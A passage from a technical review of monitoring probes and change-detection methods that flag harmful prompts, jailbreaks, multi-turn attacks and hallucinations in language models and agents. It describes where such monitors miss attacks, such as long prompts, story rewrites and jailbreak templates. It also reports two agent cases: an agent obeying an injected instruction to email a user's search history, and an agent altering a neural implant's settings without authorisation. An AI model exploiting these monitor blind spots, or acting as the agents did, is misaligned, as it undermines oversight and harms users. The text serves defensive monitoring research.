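| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of exponential average, gain 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, weights trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, weights trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

All probes except the last were trained only on short prompts, and the thresholds were also set on short prompts. The plain average missed nearly every attack. Attention did little better, even though it can in principle pick out the important tokens. Its weights are proportional to the exponential of a learned relevance score. For one token to get half of the total weight, its score must exceed the others' by about 6.9 in a 1,000-token prompt and by about 13.8 in a million-token one. Training on short prompts does not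 require a probe to learn such a large gap.

The maximum-based rules found the attacks but flagged many harmless prompts, partly because the rule changed after training. The exponential average used weights trained with a plain average, and the worse of the two MultiMax probes used weights trained with attention. Training with the maximum cut false alarms on long prompts from 44.0% to 7.8%. The exponential average also had a gain of 0.5, which smooths no more than a three-token average. A slower average might have flagged fewer harmless prompts, but Kramár and colleagues did not report one.

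They chose the rolling window for their further experiments because it came close to the probe trained on long prompts without the expense of that training. It was weak against attacks with no single incriminating stretch, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The exponential average missed only 5% and 14% of these, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which is too many even for the first stage of a cascade.

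### Training a probe to score every token

Cunningham and colleagues build the smoothing into training. They average their probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens and compute the loss from these averages. In deployment, they replace the window with an exponential average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. With a gain of about 0.12, this average would remove as much independent noise as the training window.

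Labels that cover a whole exchange raise a separate difficulty. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss pulls the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, since half of its copies have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by the exponential of its smoothed score:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

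They set $\tau$ to 1. If an exchange had only two positions, with smoothed scores of −4 and 3, the first would get 0.1% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position. This matches deployment, where a single alarm blocks the rest of the response.

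In tests on attempts to extract weapons information, smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both lowered it most. Cunningham and colleagues cut the test conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about the million-token prompts that caused problems for Gemini's probes.

### Detecting when an unsafe state begins

An agent may work normally for thousands of tokens before it starts to do something unsafe. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is the classical method for detecting a change at an unknown time. It adds up the evidence for a change and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

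$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of the score before and after the change. In the eight-token example, the log ratio is $3(y_t - 1.5)$, and dividing by 3 leaves $y_t - 1.5$. The running totals are 0, 2.5, 1, 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. With a threshold of 4, the stray score at token 2 causes no alarm, and the unsafe passage causes one at token 7. The total was last zero at token 4, so the estimated start is token 5, which is correct. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same backtracking rule to the model's uncertainty about each token to find where an attacker's added text begins.

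Because of the reset, a long harmless history can't build up a large negative total that later evidence would have to overcome. A long text still gives more chances for a false alarm, so engineers describe the false alarm rate by the average number of harmless tokens between alarms, $\gamma$. For large $\gamma$, the average delay of any detector is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average evidence that each token provides after the change, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p_1$ from $p_0$. CUSUM reaches this limit if both distributions are known and the readings are independent.

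*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested how close real detectors come to the theoretical minimum delay in noticing that a model has started to make things up. The detectors used 33 features per token, consisting of text statistics, checks of whether one text supports another, and token probabilities, but no activations. Of the 2,700 test responses, 943 contained a hallucination. Itkin allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless tokens, and at that rate the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens.

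| Detector | Average delay when it caught the start |
|---|---|
| CUSUM with Gaussian distributions | 41 tokens |
| Linear classifier on each token | 31 tokens |
| Nonlinear classifier on each token | 18 tokens |
| Recurrent network that reads tokens in order | 11–13 tokens |

The textbook version of CUSUM did worst because the Gaussian distributions fit the features badly. Most of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring each token better, and Itkin attributes only about a quarter of the advantage to accumulating evidence. A developer with a weak probe should therefore improve the probe before adding a CUSUM.

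The absolute results are poor. Every detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm came around the time the passage ended. The false alarm rate was also far too high for deployment. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so if alarms were independent, around 70% of clean responses would trigger at least one. Allowing an alarm in only 1% of clean responses would raise $\gamma$ to roughly 10,000 and double the minimum delay to 2.6 tokens, and real detectors would presumably slow down too.

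Token scores also depend on earlier tokens, which breaks the assumptions behind the usual false alarm formulas. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar test to catch a model that has begun to repeat itself, and says that because of this dependence, developers must measure the false alarm rate on real data.

CUSUM can also add up scores over the turns of a conversation instead of over tokens. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect attackers who lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. Before each reply, it reads the activations at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, turns them into a risk score and adds this to the running total. If the total is high but below the threshold, a small network simulates how the conversation might continue with hostile and ordinary messages. A large difference between the two simulations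 also triggers an alarm.

On three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. The best competing method gave 0.31 to 0.55 turns of warning, and text classifiers that judged each turn separately were late. Yan and colleagues say the simulated futures provided most of the early warning and CUSUM limited false alarms. The system still flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations.

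### Evidence that fades before the last token

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt relies on the model to carry all the relevant information there in a form the probe can use. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines what happens when the model does not. Doda trained probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then placed harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, such as role-play instructions.

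The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside templates. Making the probes larger did not reliably help. Widening their internal layer from 64 to 1,024 units raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

Doda next ran the same probes at every token. Software could locate the original request word for word in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score inside the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. However, taking the maximum score over all tokens also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A high score inside the request is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm.

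A hidden Markov model did much better. Such a model assumes that a sequence moves between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities, and that each state produces its own distribution of readings. It is a counterpart of the Kalman filter for states that switch instead of drifting. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 principal components and fitted two models with two states each, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. The score for a prompt with $T$ tokens is

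$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

where $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of compressed activations. The threshold came from the plain training prompts alone.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, hidden Markov model | Last-token misses recovered | XSTest flagged, last token | XSTest flagged, hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
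| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The large improvement in both kinds of error may not come from following the order of the tokens. The hidden Markov model also reads every token and uses a different kind of classifier. Fitting one Gaussian distribution per class, with no transitions between states, would show how much the order adds. The test also lacks harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the method may be reacting to the template's strange wording and not to the request.

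Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose missed cases, not as a deployable monitor. It scores a complete prompt and divides by $T$, so the score is an average over the whole text. Averaging would probably hide a short harmful passage in a very long document, as it did with Gemini's plain-average probe.

### Scoring an agent before it finishes

*Agent Safety From Within* also gives one score to a complete record of an agent at work. Its main probe joins the activation at the last token to the average activation over all tokens. Each activation depends only on the text up to that token, so the same probe can also score an unfinished record, and the study tries this on two cases.

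In one example, a user asks an agent to find a note about a budget. The note contains an instruction to email a week of search history to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The probe's score was 0.31 after the user's request and 0.98 once the agent had searched for the note. A threshold of 0.5 would have triggered an alarm before the agent retrieved or sent the history.

In the other, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. The score was already 0.81 after the request, before the agent acted. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have stopped the agent at that point, and would presumably also stop agents that were about to refuse or ask for permission. The study suggests using a looser threshold early on and a stricter one later, but leaves the calibration to future work. An observer that started from a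 low estimate would have a similar effect, because it would raise an alarm only after several high readings. Hollinsworth and colleagues' joint probes, which combine tokens and layers, instead learn from examples how much weight to give each token.

Two hand-picked cases can't show how often early alarms would be right. Measuring that would require records labeled at every step and a count of the useful tasks the monitor interrupts.

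### Observers for the activations themselves

All the methods so far track a score or a compressed version of the activations. Kiruluta proposes a Kalman filter for a transformer's full activations. After each token, the method compares the actual token with the model's predicted probabilities and corrects the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + K\,(e - s)$$

Here $s$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e$ has a 1 for the token that appeared and zeros elsewhere. Kiruluta suggests that this would reduce hallucinations when a model processes unfamiliar text.

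In the experiment, Kiruluta trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text with a Kalman-style method and applied the activation correction at test time. Its perplexity on ordinary text was 88.4, almost the same as the 88.7 of a model trained with Adam, a standard gradient descent method. On text with missing tokens and an altered vocabulary, its perplexity was 98.2, compared with 110.3 for the Adam model. The two models differ in their training as well as in the correction, so the results don't show how much the correction contributed. Kiruluta did not measure hallucinations or unsafe states, or test a large model.

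The idea also fits monitoring poorly. A Kalman filter is useful when the state is uncertain, but the operator already has the exact activations. When the model generates the next token itself, it samples that token from $s$, so the difference $e - s$ is only sampling noise. Changing the activations also alters the model's behaviour, which a monitor should not do.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) provides better evidence that an observer's quality matters when someone acts on its estimates. Erramilli trained a small transformer on sequences produced by two independent hidden Markov processes. For this data, a formula gives the exact probability of each hidden state after every token, so the error of any observer is known. Erramilli built ten observers of varying quality, including one that used only the latest token, and used each one's estimates to edit the activations and push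 one of the two states towards a target. The model, the edit direction and the rule for edit size stayed the same. Observers with larger errors led to larger control errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

Erramilli fairly calls this a necessary sanity check, since some of the observers were made worse on purpose. A second experiment shows that good control of the target doesn't prove that the observer tracks only the target. Erramilli mixed half of the unrelated state into both the estimate and the edit direction. The squared error on the target still fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with the exact estimate, but movement in the unrelated state rose from 0.037 to 0.079. *ObserverBench* (2026), another test in a small transformer, found that an observer needed a term for the product of two variables when the target depended on their interaction, but that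 the extra term did not help when the target was a simple sum.

Both studies concern steering a model, and neither measures how well an observer raises alarms. Erramilli's experiment still matters for monitors because a linear probe recovered the exact log-odds of the target state with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, although those odds depend on the whole sequence so far. The transformer had already combined the evidence from earlier tokens, so an outside filter could add almost nothing. Doda's jailbreaks show that a probe can't always rely on this in a large model. A developer can test whether a filter helps by comparing a probe on the current token with the same probe followed by an exponential average, at the same false positive rate.
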